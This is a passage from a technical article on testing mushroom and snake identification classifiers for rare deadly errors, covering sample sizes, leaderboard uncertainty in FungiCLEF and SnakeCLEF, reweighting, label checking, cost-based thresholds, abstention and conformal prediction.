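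Collecting images at random is a slow way to reach these numbers. At the 4.2% prevalence that Tan and colleagues found in the FungiCLEF 2024 validation images, it would take about 7,200 random images to get 300 of poisonous species, and 72,000 to get 3,000. If a single deadly species makes up one find in a thousand, it would take 300,000 finds to get 300 specimens of it.

Pooling the species makes the target easier to reach, but the bound then applies only to that mixture. If a classifier misses none of 290 fly agarics and 10 death caps, the result supports a miss rate below 1% for people who encounter the two species in that proportion. For death caps alone, the upper bound is 26%. Testing 300 specimens of each of the 49 poisonous species would take 14,700, more than the number of poisonous images in the whole training set. Most evaluators will have to choose a few deadly species to test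 thoroughly and accept weaker evidence on the rest.

### Several photographs of one specimen

The rule assumes independent cases, but photographs of the same mushroom aren't independent. They share its odd colour and the missing ring on its stem, as well as the lighting and the camera. If the system gets one wrong, it will probably get the others wrong too.

A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. With *m* photographs of each specimen and a correlation of *ρ* between the errors on them, *n* photographs are worth about

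$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 300 photographs of 100 death caps, with a correlation of 0.8. They are worth about 115 cases, and the upper bound after a clean run rises from 1% to 2.6%. It is simpler and safer to count specimens. The same caution applies to ten mushrooms from one patch, or to a museum drawer of snakes that one person photographed in an afternoon.

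In the contest data, the number of images can be much larger than the number of separate observations. The FungiCLEF 2024 test set has 41,177 images from 22,412 observations. In SnakeCLEF 2024, the Central American test set has 5,188 images of 1,370 snakes, or nearly four per snake, while the Indian test set has about 1.2 per snake.

Extra photographs also help the system. In Etheredge's experiments, averaging over the photographs of each specimen lowered one model's poison cost from 0.277 to 0.181. If an app's users typically take a single picture, the test should give the system only one.

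All photographs of a specimen also have to be in the same set, either training or test. The Danish Fungi 2020 paper describes a random split by image, which would let a classifier train on one photograph of a mushroom and be tested on another. FungiTastic avoids this by splitting by year, with finds up to 2021 for training and those from 2023 for testing. Pretraining can also cause overlap. Many developers start from models trained on ImageNet, which contains 43 of the 5,794 test images in CUB-200-2011, a popular bird dataset. That is only 0.74%, but an evaluator measuring a miss rate below 1% can't ignore it.

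### Less than one mushroom apart

Readers can learn little about rare errors from a leaderboard, and the FungiCLEF 2024 poison cost is an example. Picek and colleagues report that the three best scores on the private part of the test set, which the organisers held back for the final results, were 0.072, 0.081 and 0.082 (lower is better). Each score is an average over the observations in that part, so the effect of one error depends on how many there are.

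The organisers say that 80% of the 22,412 observations are public and 20% are private. Earlier contests, including SnakeCLEF 2022, used the reverse split, so it is worth checking this figure against Etheredge's results. If only a fifth of the observations, about 4,480, were public, each misidentified observation would change the error rate by 0.00022, and two different error rates would differ by at least that much. But Etheredge lists public error rates of 0.2944 and 0.2945 for two models, which differ by less than 0.0002 even after allowing for rounding. The public part must therefore have more than 5,000 observations, which is consistent with the stated split.

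That leaves about 4,480 private observations. A dangerous miss costs 100 points, so one miss moves the score by

$$\frac{100}{4{,}480} \approx 0.022$$

The gap between first and third place is 0.010, less than half the penalty for missing one poisonous mushroom. With the opposite split, it would still be less than the penalty for missing two. A score of 0.072 is about 323 points, so the leading system missed at most three poisonous mushrooms. It may have missed three and raised 23 false alarms, or missed none and raised 323. The published score doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to a forager.

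Suppose it missed three. If poisonous species were about as common in the private part as in the validation data, there were roughly 190 of them, and the miss rate was about 1.6%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 4.6%. With that uncertainty, the score could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.20, a range that easily includes all three leaders' scores.

Scores differ between the two parts of the test set by about as much as one would expect from this. Chiu, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning*, report one model's poison cost as 0.165 on the public part and 0.129 on the private part, a difference of between one and two private misses. Tan and colleagues' best score on the public part was 0.135, far behind Wolf and colleagues' 0.070, but Tan and colleagues finished first on the private part with 0.072. That improvement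 corresponds to about three mushrooms and may partly reflect a different submission.

Even the third-place score is in doubt. The organisers' overview gives Etheredge 0.082, but his own paper gives 0.161 and Wolf and colleagues give 0.163 for his best overall entry. If the higher figures are right, he was about four misses behind the leader.

An interval for a fixed system doesn't include the variation that retraining adds. Etheredge trained the same type of model on three different splits of the data and got poison costs of 0.204, 0.177 and 0.176 on the public part. Chiu and colleagues' models from one split had costs between 0.41 and 0.43, and those from another had costs between 0.28 and 0.32, although all their accuracies were within three points. A developer who retrains a system before release should test it again.

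### Oversampling and reweighting

An evaluator who needs thousands of deadly specimens has to search for them, starting with a list of the species that kill where the system will be used. The evaluator then sets a quota for each species and fills it from archives, museums, poison centres and collectors. Copies, crops and mirror images of existing photographs don't count towards the quota because they add no new specimens.

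The second step is to add harmless lookalikes, which cause many of the false alarms. The SnakeCLEF 2024 overview by Picek and colleagues gives examples from Central America, where both people and AI systems often confuse harmless mimics with venomous coral snakes. The terciopelo, a pit viper responsible for most bites in the region, also has several harmless lookalikes. The evaluator should take such pairs from field guides and records of past poisonings or bites, because picking them from one system's mistakes would make the test unfairly hard for that system.

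A test set built this way contains far too many dangerous specimens, so its raw average no longer describes ordinary use. The third step is to weight each group back to its expected share. If group *g* makes up a share $\pi_g$ of what users will submit, and the system's average cost on that group is $\bar{W}_g$, then

$$\text{expected cost} = \sum_g \pi_g \bar{W}_g$$

Here is an invented example with 4,000 specimens.

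| Group | Tested | Errors | Error rate | Expected share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly species | 1,000 | 4 misses | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Harmless lookalikes | 1,000 | 150 false alarms | 15% | 5% |
| Other harmless species | 2,000 | 40 false alarms | 2% | 94.5% |

With a cost of 1,000 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the raw average cost is 1.05 per specimen. Reweighting reduces it to 0.046, with misses contributing 0.020, lookalikes 0.0075 and other species 0.019, so the raw figure was more than twenty times too high. A random sample of 4,000 would need no reweighting, but it would contain only about 20 deadly specimens. Even if the classifier missed none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 14%. Oversampling lowers that bound to 0.9% with the same total number of specimens.

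The weight for each specimen is its group's share in use divided by the group's share of the test set. This ratio is easy to invert by mistake. Chiu and colleagues, who weighted their training data in a similar way, describe the ratio correctly in words but print its inverse as the formula.

The shares should come from the photographs people actually submit, with experts identifying a random sample. A contest dataset is a poor substitute. People who photograph mushrooms as a hobby probably submit a different mix from people about to cook them, and a hospital treating suspected poisonings will see yet another mix. The mix also changes over the year. In the Danish data, *Boletus* mushrooms almost disappear in January. The evaluator can recompute the expected cost for each of these settings from the same error rates, without collecting more photographs.

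### Species the system has never seen

Danish Fungi 2020 covers 1,604 species, but the Danish atlas has published photographs of 6,347. A system trained on those 1,604 will be shown many of the others, and it can only label them "unknown" or give them a wrong name. Some of them will be dangerous. The SnakeCLEF 2024 dataset covers 28 of the 32 medically important venomous snakes of southern Africa and 38 of the 43 in its four Central American countries. A test restricted to species in the dataset can't measure how a classifier handles the nine that are missing.

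The test set therefore needs unseen species, and the evaluator has to record which of them are poisonous. How many to include depends on the system's training list. The FungiTastic open-set test adds only about 1,700 observations of 1,000 unseen species to about 48,000 observations of familiar ones, while in the FungiCLEF 2022 test about 30% of observations were of unseen species. The reweighting should treat unseen species as a separate group, divided into harmless and dangerous. Where local examples of unseen poisonous species are scarce, the evaluator can use specimens from another continent to check whether the system tends to identify unfamiliar mushrooms as edible species, but not to estimate how often this will happen locally.

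### Checking the labels

When errors are weighted by harm, a single wrong label can change the ranking, whereas a few make little difference in an ordinary test. If someone has labelled an edible mushroom as poisonous and the system correctly calls it edible, the system gets a penalty of 100. In the private part of FungiCLEF 2024, that penalty adds 0.022 to the system's score (lower is better), which is twice the gap between first and third place. If 0.1% of the harmless private observations had such labels, a system that identified all of them correctly would have about 0.096 added to its score, more than the winner's entire score.

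The opposite mistake is worse for users. If a death cap is labeled edible, the test counts a warning as a false alarm and a potentially deadly error as a correct answer.

Picek and colleagues cite label-error rates of 4.4% for CUB-200-2011 and about 4% for the fine-grained classes in ImageNet. The Danish mushroom labels are probably much better. The atlas gives each proposed name a reliability score based on how rare the species is, where and when it normally grows, and how often the user has been right before. Other users can add their agreement, the atlas approves a name at 80 points, and a small group of specialists can overrule it. But even 99.5% correct labels would not be enough to measure a miss rate of 0.1%, because a perfect system would appear to miss five of every 1,000 specimens labeled deadly.

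Since 2019 the atlas has also used an image-recognition system to help users identify their finds. If the system suggests the wrong name and people accept it, the label will be wrong, and a later program that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct.

Labels from DNA sequencing avoid that problem, and FungiTastic includes a test set of 2,041 observations of 725 species labeled this way. If poisonous species were as common in this set as in the contest, only about 85 of the observations would be poisonous, so a test with no misses would only support the claim that the miss rate is below about 3.5%. The set is good for checking other labels but too small to certify a system.

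For the main test set, two specialists should independently identify every dangerous specimen and every lookalike without seeing the system's answers. Reviewing only the cases the system got "wrong" saves time, but it corrects the labelling errors that lower the system's score and leaves those that raise it. If the specialists can't agree on a photograph, the evaluator should put it in a separate group and report the results for that group. Dropping it would make the test easier than real life, where people often photograph ambiguous mushrooms.

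The toxicity labels need checking as well. FungiTastic counts non-edible species as poisonous because they too can cause serious illness. This is cautious for an app, but in a test it may inflate the measured sensitivity by adding easy specimens that nobody would think of eating to the poisonous class.

### Reporting the uncertainty

The report should give the number of misses and the number of specimens for each deadly species, then an interval for the miss rate, and only then the expected cost. In the example above, four misses in 1,000 give an upper bound of 0.9% on the miss rate. Using that bound in the formula raises the expected cost from 0.046 to about 0.07, so the misses could be causing more harm than all the false alarms together.

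The bootstrap, a common way to get confidence intervals, redraws cases from the test set many times and recalculates the score each time. It fails when the system has missed nothing, because every redraw also has zero misses and the interval has no width. The 3/*n* rule, or the exact calculation behind it, still works in that case. When there are some misses, the bootstrap should redraw specimens rather than photographs.

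These intervals hold only if the developer hasn't tuned the system on the same cases. FungiCLEF 2024 allowed five submissions a day, and ten a day in the last two weeks, for a total of more than 400. Wolf and colleagues chose one of their settings because it did best on the public part of the test set. Their best overall entry had a poison cost of 0.070 on the public part and 0.090 on the private part, but the difference amounts to about one mushroom, which is too small to show whether tuning or luck caused it. The evaluator should keep the final test set secret and use it sparingly.

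### Photographs from people who need an answer

Reweighting corrects the mix of species, but it assumes that the system recognizes a death cap equally well in an archive photograph and in one taken in a user's kitchen. Archive photographs often come from enthusiasts who know which features to show, while someone with a snake in the garage photographs whatever they can see of it.

SnakeCLEF 2024 included a test closer to this situation. Its southern African part had 462 observations of 80 species. Many of the observations came from people in the region who wanted to know what snake they had seen, and the organisers call it their most realistic data. The best team scored about 76% there, against 81% in India and 91% in Central America. The score combines macro F1 with the rates of the different venomous and harmless confusions, and 100% is perfect.

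Dividing the winning team's penalty points by the number of observations listed for each region gives 0.77 points per snake in both southern Africa and India, and 0.24 in Central America. By this measure, the realistic southern African test was as hard as the Indian one, which the organisers single out as the most difficult. The organisers describe the southern African penalties as relatively low, and the overview suggests that the region's smaller number of mimics may explain the difference. But they are comparing totals of 358 points in southern Africa and 1,844 in India, where the test is five times as large.

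The drop can't all be attributed to the photographs, because the regions have different snakes and the training data cover some countries much better than others. The Central American and Indian photographs were also private and had never been published online, so they too were new to the systems. A fair measurement would compare the same species from both kinds of source. Background information can cause a similar problem. One SnakeCLEF 2022 team found that adding all the available location data improved its validation score but sharply lowered its test score.

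A realistic sample is rarely big enough to measure deadly misses directly. Even if a quarter of the 462 southern African snakes were venomous, a test in which the system missed none of them would only support a miss rate below about 2.6%. The 215 Czech observations in the FungiCLEF 2024 test, which the organisers added mainly to prevent cheating, would contain about nine poisonous mushrooms. But a few hundred photographs from real users are enough to compare error rates on common species and their lookalikes. If the error rate on the users' photographs is twice that on the archive photographs, the evaluator has good reason to expect more deadly misses in use than the large test set showed.

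## Turning probabilities into answers: thresholds and abstention

Answering with the most probable species is the right rule when all errors cost the same. For other cost matrices Elkan gives a more general rule, which is to work out the expected cost of each possible answer and give the cheapest. For a photograph *x*, the expected cost of answer *a* is

$$R(a \mid x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, W(y, a)$$

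where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to species *y*, and *W* is the cost matrix.

The poison matrix has only two groups, so the sum is short. Let *P* be the total probability of all the poisonous species and *r* the cost ratio. Answering "edible" has an expected cost of *rP*, and answering "poisonous" has an expected cost of 1 − *P*. The second is lower when

$$P > \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

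At the 100-to-1 ratio that the FungiCLEF organisers chose, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

| Cost ratio | Flag when the total dangerous probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 (accuracy) | 50% |
| 2.5 (SnakeCLEF) | 29% |
| 30 (the dermatologist who would remove 30 moles) | 3.2% |
| 100 (FungiCLEF) | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Software for two-class problems usually defaults to a decision threshold of 50%, which scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* calls "most likely not optimal". If right answers also do harm, as when a patient who needed antivenom still suffers its side effects, Elkan's formula counts only the extra harm from the error.

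Suppose a classifier assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.97 for an edible species, 0.02 for a poisonous one and 0.01 for another edible one. Calling a poisonous mushroom edible has a harm of 100, calling an edible one poisonous has a harm of 1, and confusing the two edible species has none. Answering with the leading edible species then has an expected harm of 0.02 × 100 = 2, while answering with the poisonous species has an expected harm of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. The poisonous species is therefore the less harmful answer, even though it is 98% likely to be wrong by the classifier's own probabilities.

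The score used to rank the 2024 teams also adds 1 for any wrong name. This makes the choice much closer, with an expected penalty of 2.03 for the edible answer and 1.96 for the poisonous one. Under SnakeCLEF's penalties, the same probabilities give 0.11 for the harmless answer and 1.96 for the venomous one, so the system should output "harmless".

A contest entry has to give a single label, and here the label that protects the forager is unlikely to be the right species. An app can name the edible species as the most likely match and still tell the user not to eat the mushroom, because about one in fifty similar mushrooms is poisonous.

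The rule extends to poisons of different severity. At 1,000 baskets for a death and 10 for a night of vomiting, a forager should discard a mushroom when

$$1{,}000\,P_{\text{deadly}} + 10\,P_{\text{sickening}} > P_{\text{edible}}$$

A 5% chance of a sickening species is then acceptable, but a 0.2% chance of a deadly one isn't.

### Two thresholds from the mushroom contest

Two teams in FungiCLEF 2024 stopped always answering with the most probable species and reported the effect on the validation data. Wolf and colleagues answer with the most probable poisonous species if its probability is higher than the top species' probability divided by some factor. With a factor of 10, a poisonous species with a probability above 0.06 replaces an edible top species at 0.60.

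| Factor | Poison cost | Species error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.181 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.411 |
| 5 | 0.106 | 0.413 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.416 |
| 20 | 0.079 | 0.421 |

Per thousand observations, a factor of 10 lowers the penalty by 105 points, which means at least one fewer dangerous miss, but the system gets about six more species names wrong. Every row uses the same model, so the whole gain comes from turning its probabilities into answers differently.

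Tan and colleagues pool the 49 poisonous species into one class. Their first model classifies a mushroom as one of 1,555 edible species or as "poisonous", and it chooses "poisonous" whenever the pooled probability exceeds a threshold. A second model, trained only on poisonous species, then identifies the species.

| Threshold | Poison cost |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.258 |
| 0.15 | 0.237 |
| 0.10 | 0.204 |
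| 0.05 | 0.184 |
| 0.01 | 0.123 |

The cost was still falling at the lowest threshold they tried, so the best value may be lower still.

### One poisonous species or all of them

Tan and colleagues' rule has the same form as the derived one, but Wolf and colleagues' rule does not, and the two give different results on the worked photograph. Tan and colleagues' system flags the mushroom because the pooled probability of 0.02 is above 0.01. Wolf and colleagues' system, with a factor of 10, does not flag it because no poisonous species has a probability above 0.097.

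A factor of 100 would match the derived rule if every photograph left only two possible species. But photographs often leave several, and then no single factor gives the right answer every time.

| | Several poisonous candidates | Several edible candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Leading edible species | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Poisonous species | ten at 0.005 each | one at 0.005 |
| Other edible species | 0.05 in total | 0.955 in total |
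| Derived rule at 100 to 1 | flag (5% in total) | pass (0.5%) |
| Ratio rule, factor 10 | pass | flag |
| Ratio rule, factor 100 | pass | flag |

The several-poisonous case is more worrying. It could arise when a photograph shows that a mushroom may belong to a group with many poisonous members but not which member it is. Passing the mushroom has an expected loss of 5, against 0.95 for flagging it, yet the ratio rule passes it because the rule compares species one at a time and no single poisonous species is probable enough. The several-edible case could arise from a blurred photograph of something brown. The most probable species then has such a low probability that almost any poisonous species can displace it, which produces a false alarm.

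This may be partly why Wolf and colleagues' penalty score stopped falling at a factor of about 10, when the contest's own ratio suggests a factor nearer 100. Many of the validation photographs show species absent from the training data, and a model is likely to spread its probability thinly over those photographs. But the difference in penalty between factors of 10 and 20 is only about 90 points across the 30,131 validation observations that Etheredge counts, which is less than the penalty for one dangerous miss. Wolf and colleagues used 13 in their final system and report nothing above 20 on the validation data, so it is hard to say which factor is best.

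### Does a stated 1% mean 1%?

The derived rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. For example, if the classifier gives each mushroom in a group a 1% chance of being poisonous, about 1% of the group should be poisonous. Mistaking a 3% chance for 1% doesn't affect the decision when the threshold is 50%, but with a threshold of 1% it can change whether the forager eats the mushroom. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.5% when the true figure is 2%, the system passes the mushroom at an expected cost of 2, whereas flagging it would have had an expected cost of 0.98.

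The usual summaries of calibration average the gap between stated and observed frequencies over all photographs, so an average error of one or two percentage points counts as excellent. The evaluator has to check low probabilities separately, and few dangerous specimens fall in that range. Suppose 100 photographs each have a stated probability of about 1% of showing a poisonous specimen, and one of them does. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, which is too wide to be useful. With ten poisonous specimens among 1,000 such photographs, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which is narrow enough to detect a threefold error.

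Checking all the passed photographs together takes fewer dangerous specimens. The evaluator adds up the classifier's probabilities that each one is dangerous to get the expected number of dangerous specimens, then compares it with the number the experts find. If the probabilities for 20,000 passed photographs add up to 20, a count from 12 to 29 could be due to chance. Finding 60 would mean that the small probabilities are about three times too low. If the test set oversamples deadly species, the evaluator needs to reweight both totals first, or the probabilities will look far too low.

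Some common training methods distort small probabilities by design. In label smoothing, the developer doesn't tell the model that a photograph shows its labelled species with certainty. A share *ε* of the label goes to all *K* species equally, and a model that fits these labels perfectly will output

$$p_{\text{smoothed}}(y \mid x) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,p(y \mid x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Label smoothing discourages overconfidence and makes little difference to the top answer. But with 1,604 species, 49 of them poisonous, an *ε* of 0.1 gives the poisonous species a combined probability of 0.3% even on a photograph of an unmistakable chanterelle. The correct threshold for a ratio of 100 therefore rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.

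Wolf and colleagues trained with "a smoothing value of 0.9". If that is the share left on the true species, the distortion is the modest one just described. If it is the share spread over all the species, the poisonous group would get at least 2.7% on every photograph, and a system applying the 1% rule would flag every mushroom. Wolf and colleagues didn't measure how smoothing affects small probabilities. It distorts their ratio rule less, because that rule compares two species instead of adding up the 49 small amounts.

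A developer can correct the probabilities after training. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing the order of the species. But a number fitted mostly to common edible species may not correct the probabilities for poisonous ones. Fitting a correction directly to the pooled dangerous probability is probably better, if there are at least several dozen dangerous specimens to fit it on.

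For models that rank cases well but produce poor probabilities, Elkan suggests the simpler remedy of finding the best threshold by experiment. Wolf and colleagues chose their factor in much the same way. The drawback is that a threshold tuned on one dataset may not be the best for another. Etheredge, for instance, found that an entropy limit of 6 for answering "unknown" worked best on his validation data but didn't seem best on the contest's test set.

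Calibration also depends on how common dangerous items are. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability *p* when the prevalence changes from *b* to *b′*, which in terms of odds is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose a classifier learned from data in which 4.4% of the images were poisonous, as in FungiCLEF, and gives a mushroom a 2% chance of being poisonous. If only 0.5% of what users photograph is poisonous, that probability should be about 0.2%, and the mushroom passes. In a clinic where half the specimens are poisonous, it should be about 31% for the same photograph. The formula assumes that the mix of species within each group stays the same. That may not be true, since a clinic probably sees a different mix of poisonous species than a hobbyist does.

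### Building the costs into training

Instead of moving the threshold, a developer can train the model so that its top answer is already the cautious one. The oldest method is to change the mix of training examples. Elkan proves that dividing the number of harmless examples by *r* makes a learner with a built-in threshold of 50% behave as if its threshold were 1/(1 + *r*). At a ratio of 100 to 1, the 282,961 edible images in the FungiCLEF training set would shrink to about 2,830, fewer than two for each edible species. Giving each edible image a hundredth of its original weight has the same effect in theory and keeps every image.

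Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. He found that rebalancing made little difference to what the standard methods of the time learned. His analysis covers decision trees and Bayesian classifiers, so it doesn't settle whether this holds for neural networks, for which the contest entries are a better guide.

Tan and colleagues added their components one at a time. All three versions below pool the poisonous species and use entropy to detect unknown ones.

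| System | Poison cost | Species error |
|---|---|---|
| No cost weighting | 0.483 | 0.365 |
| With cost-weighted training | 0.287 | 0.381 |
| With cost-weighted training and a threshold of 0.01 | 0.123 | 0.395 |

The cost-weighted training and the threshold each removed a large part of the cost, and each lowered accuracy by a similar amount. But no experiment used the threshold without the cost-weighted training, and the threshold might have achieved most of the reduction by itself.

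Etheredge's mushroom model also improved when he added a poison term to its training, from 0.418 to 0.307, and its species error fell. Since he had put the weight of 100 on the wrong class, the gain can hardly have come from weighting dangerous misses correctly. More likely, the poison labels helped the model learn features that separate poisonous species from edible ones. Chiu and colleagues gave a poisonous-or-edible term a tenth of the weight of the species term. With no change of threshold, their model had a poison cost of 0.129 and a species error of only 0.216 on the private test data.

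In the snake contest, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Multibranch Co-training to Mine Venomous Feature Representation*, gave their network two extra branches during training, one for venomous species and one for harmless ones, and removed them before use. One model's contest score rose from 81.1 to 84.5 and its accuracy from 67.1% to 70.6%, though the test procedure also changed slightly. Better training can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas moving a threshold reduces one but increases the other.

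Further weighting can also make a model worse. In *Generalizable Training Techniques for Fine-Grained Long-Tailed Image Recognition*, Etheredge trains a snake classifier with a loss that multiplies each species' probability by the penalty for answering with it. When he also weighted rare species more heavily, the total penalty on the public test rose from 1,052 to 1,149 for one model and from 1,125 to 1,248 for another. He assumed that calibration didn't matter for a single model, because his system always answered with the most probable species. That is true of his system, but under SnakeCLEF's scoring a different answer often has a lower expected penalty. If a harmless species has a probability of 0.6 and a venomous one 0.4, the expected penalty is 2.0 for answering "harmless" and 1.2 for answering "venomous".

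Weighting the training data by the full cost ratio and also lowering the threshold to match applies the ratio twice. If the developer gives poisonous images 100 times the weight in training, the model will assign a probability of about 50% to a photograph whose true probability of being poisonous is 1%, so the right threshold is then 50%. Applying the 1% threshold to this model would flag anything with a true probability above about 0.01%, which is right for a cost ratio of 10,000.

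Tan and colleagues' system combines the two in a less predictable way. Their loss gives a penalty of 100 for labelling a poisonous species edible, 10 for the reverse, and 5 for a wrong name within the same group. Because this loss is proportional to the predicted probabilities, on its own it rewards a model for putting all the probability on the answer with the lowest expected penalty. Only the ordinary species loss used alongside it pulls the probabilities back towards realistic values. It is therefore probably a coincidence that their best threshold, 0.01, was almost exactly 1/101.

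In practice, it is better to account for the relative harm of errors in the threshold than in training. The developer can change the threshold immediately when someone revises the estimate of relative harm, and can use the same model with a 1% threshold for foragers and a 50% threshold for a fungus survey. Cost-weighted training is still worth trying because it may produce a better model, provided the developer recalibrates the probabilities afterwards.

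A threshold should also take the probabilities into account. In *Watch out Venomous Snake Species*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) answered "venomous" whenever the model's confidence was low and any of its top five guesses was a venomous species. This raised their SnakeCLEF score from 91.98 to 93.65. But the rule treats a venomous fifth guess at 0.1% the same as a venomous second guess at 30%, so adding up the probabilities of the venomous species would probably have worked better.

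### Declining to answer

A system can also hand the case to a person, and in 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when it should. In the simplest form of his rule, every error has a penalty of 1 and every refusal to answer has a penalty of *d*, so the system should answer only if its top probability is at least 1 − *d*. The FungiCLEF track for biologists set a penalty of 0.1 for an unnecessary "unknown", so a system should name a species from the training data only when it is at least 90% sure.

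When errors have unequal costs, abstaining is one more answer in the expected-cost rule. Suppose an expert check costs a fifth as much as discarding a basket, and the expert is always right.

| Probability of poisonous | Cost of "edible" | Cost of "poisonous" | Cost of a check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.2 | "edible" |
| 2% | 2 | 0.98 | 0.2 | check |
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | check |
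| 90% | 90 | 0.1 | 0.2 | "poisonous" |

The system should refer a mushroom to an expert whenever its probability of being poisonous is between 0.2% and 80%, so it refers the photograph in the worked example, at 2%. If experts miss one poisonous mushroom in 50, the expected loss from checking that photograph rises from 0.20 to 0.24, still much less than the expected loss from giving either answer without a check. If the loss from a check is as large as the loss of the basket, referral is never worthwhile.

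The simple version of Chow's rule would have accepted the classifier's answer for the photograph in the worked example, because the classifier is 97% sure of the edible species and the biologists' limit is 90%. Entropy limits would have accepted it too. The entropy of the three probabilities is about 0.15, while Tan and colleagues answer "unknown" only above 1.5, and Wolf and colleagues only above 2.5 when the most probable species is edible. Both kinds of rule measure how unsure the classifier is about the species, but a forager needs a rule based on how likely the mushroom is to be dangerous.

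In the contest, labeling more mushrooms "unknown" lowered the species error but raised the poison cost. When Tan and colleagues added their entropy rule, before any cost weighting, the error fell from 0.431 to 0.365 and the poison cost rose from 0.323 to 0.483. Etheredge's detector of unknown species reduced the error from 0.379 to 0.229 but raised the poison cost from 0.181 to 0.444. When he ignored the detector whenever the classifier's top guess was a poisonous species, the poison cost fell to 0.176 and the error rose only to 0.246. The poison cost rose only because the contest counts "unknown" as edible, but the increases still show that the detectors were changing many correct warnings to "unknown".

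Evaluators usually describe abstention with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and risk is the average harm from the answers it gives. A stricter rule for answering lowers coverage and, if the probabilities rank the cases well, also lowers risk. The following invented example uses 10,000 photographs and the same harm weights as before.

| Referred to an expert | Coverage | Dangerous misses left | Cost of checks | Cost of misses |
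|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6 | 0 | 600 |
| 500 | 95% | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 1 | 400 | 100 |

The first 500 checks prevent four misses and are clearly worth it. The next 1,500 prevent only one more and raise the total cost from 300 to 500, though they would be worth it at a cost ratio of 1,000. Judged by risk alone, the last row would be best at any ratio, because risk leaves out the cost of the checks. A system can even reach zero risk by refusing every white mushroom with gills, so the evaluator should report how many deadly and how many harmless specimens the system refused.

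### Answer sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of species that will contain the right one at a chosen minimum rate. The developer takes a calibration set of labelled photographs that the model has not trained on and notes the probability the model gave to the true species in each. With 999 photographs and a target of 90%, the developer sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 900th as the cutoff. For a new photograph, the set contains every species whose probability reaches the cutoff. It will include the true species at least 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the model is, provided the new photographs come from the same source as the calibration set.

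That 90% is an average over all photographs, so good results on common species can make up for poor results on rare ones. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, tested the method on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs covering 1,081 species. The sets were small, averaging 1.57 species, but for 421 species they contained the right name no more than half the time. The exact count is uncertain because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test images, but one would expect this pattern when a few common plants supply most of the photographs.

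Guaranteeing 90% for each species separately removes the problem, but a species with only a few calibration photographs gets no usable cutoff and has to go into every set. As a result, the average set grew to 780 species. For mushrooms, a set that size would nearly always include a deadly species, so the system would go back to flagging everything.

Ding and colleagues compromise by dividing each species' probability by how common the species is before applying the cutoff. For the photograph in the worked example, suppose the top-ranked species, which is edible, makes up 1% of all finds and the poisonous species 0.05%. Dividing turns their probabilities of 0.97 and 0.02 into scores of 97 and 40, so the poisonous species is much more likely to be included in the set. On the plant data, this cut the number of badly covered species from 421 to 180, with an average of 2.57 species per set.

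They also tried multiplying the scores of 33 threatened plants by up to 1,000. Coverage of those plants improved, the sets grew slightly, and there was no visible loss of coverage for other species. A mushroom app could do the same for deadly species. If each species' multiplier is its harm times its share of finds, the shares cancel, and the set contains every species whose probability times harm exceeds a fixed limit. This is close to the expected-cost rule, but it tests each species separately, so like the ratio rule it can miss the combined risk of ten poisonous candidates with a probability of 0.005 each.

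These adjusted scores still guarantee only the overall coverage of 90%. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) extends the guarantee to a weighted average over groups of species, with weights the user chooses. In one test on 330 plant species, the 33 rarest counted ten times as heavily as the rest. The standard sets had a weighted coverage of only 66%, although their overall coverage was 90%. The new method raised the weighted coverage to 90%.

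If an evaluator puts all the weight on deadly species, the method needs at least 1/*α* deadly calibration specimens for a permitted error rate of *α*, or 1,000 for a rate of 0.1%. With fewer, it puts every species in every set. The same happens if groups with no calibration specimens carry more weight than the permitted error rate. For example, if ten deadly species share the weight equally and two have no specimens, 20% of the weight is missing, and a 90% guarantee is possible only with sets that contain every species. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let the user reduce a group's weight after seeing how many specimens it has. This keeps the sets small, but it then guarantees little or nothing about the species with the least data.

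For a forager, the exact contents of the set matter less than whether the system lets a deadly mushroom through. Conformal risk control, an extension by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, can limit that rate directly. The developer runs the system on *n* deadly specimens and picks the highest danger threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{misses} + 1}{n + 1} \leq \text{ceiling}$$

For a ceiling of 5 misses in 1,000, risk control requires only 199 specimens if the threshold misses none of them, while the 3/*n* rule requires 600. Risk control needs fewer because it guarantees the ceiling only on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with fresh specimens. If 100 developers each set a threshold this way with 199 specimens, about 37 of them would have a true miss rate above the ceiling. A developer can use the method to choose a threshold, but the evaluator still has to test the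 result on other specimens. The method also limits only misses, so it can meet any ceiling by flagging nearly everything.

As in testing, a good pooled result can hide a bad result on the death cap. All these guarantees also require new photographs to resemble the calibration photographs, so a threshold set on archive photographs may not achieve the guaranteed rate on users' photographs. A species outside the classifier's list can never appear in an answer set.

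## Scoring a system: sensitivity, specificity and net benefit

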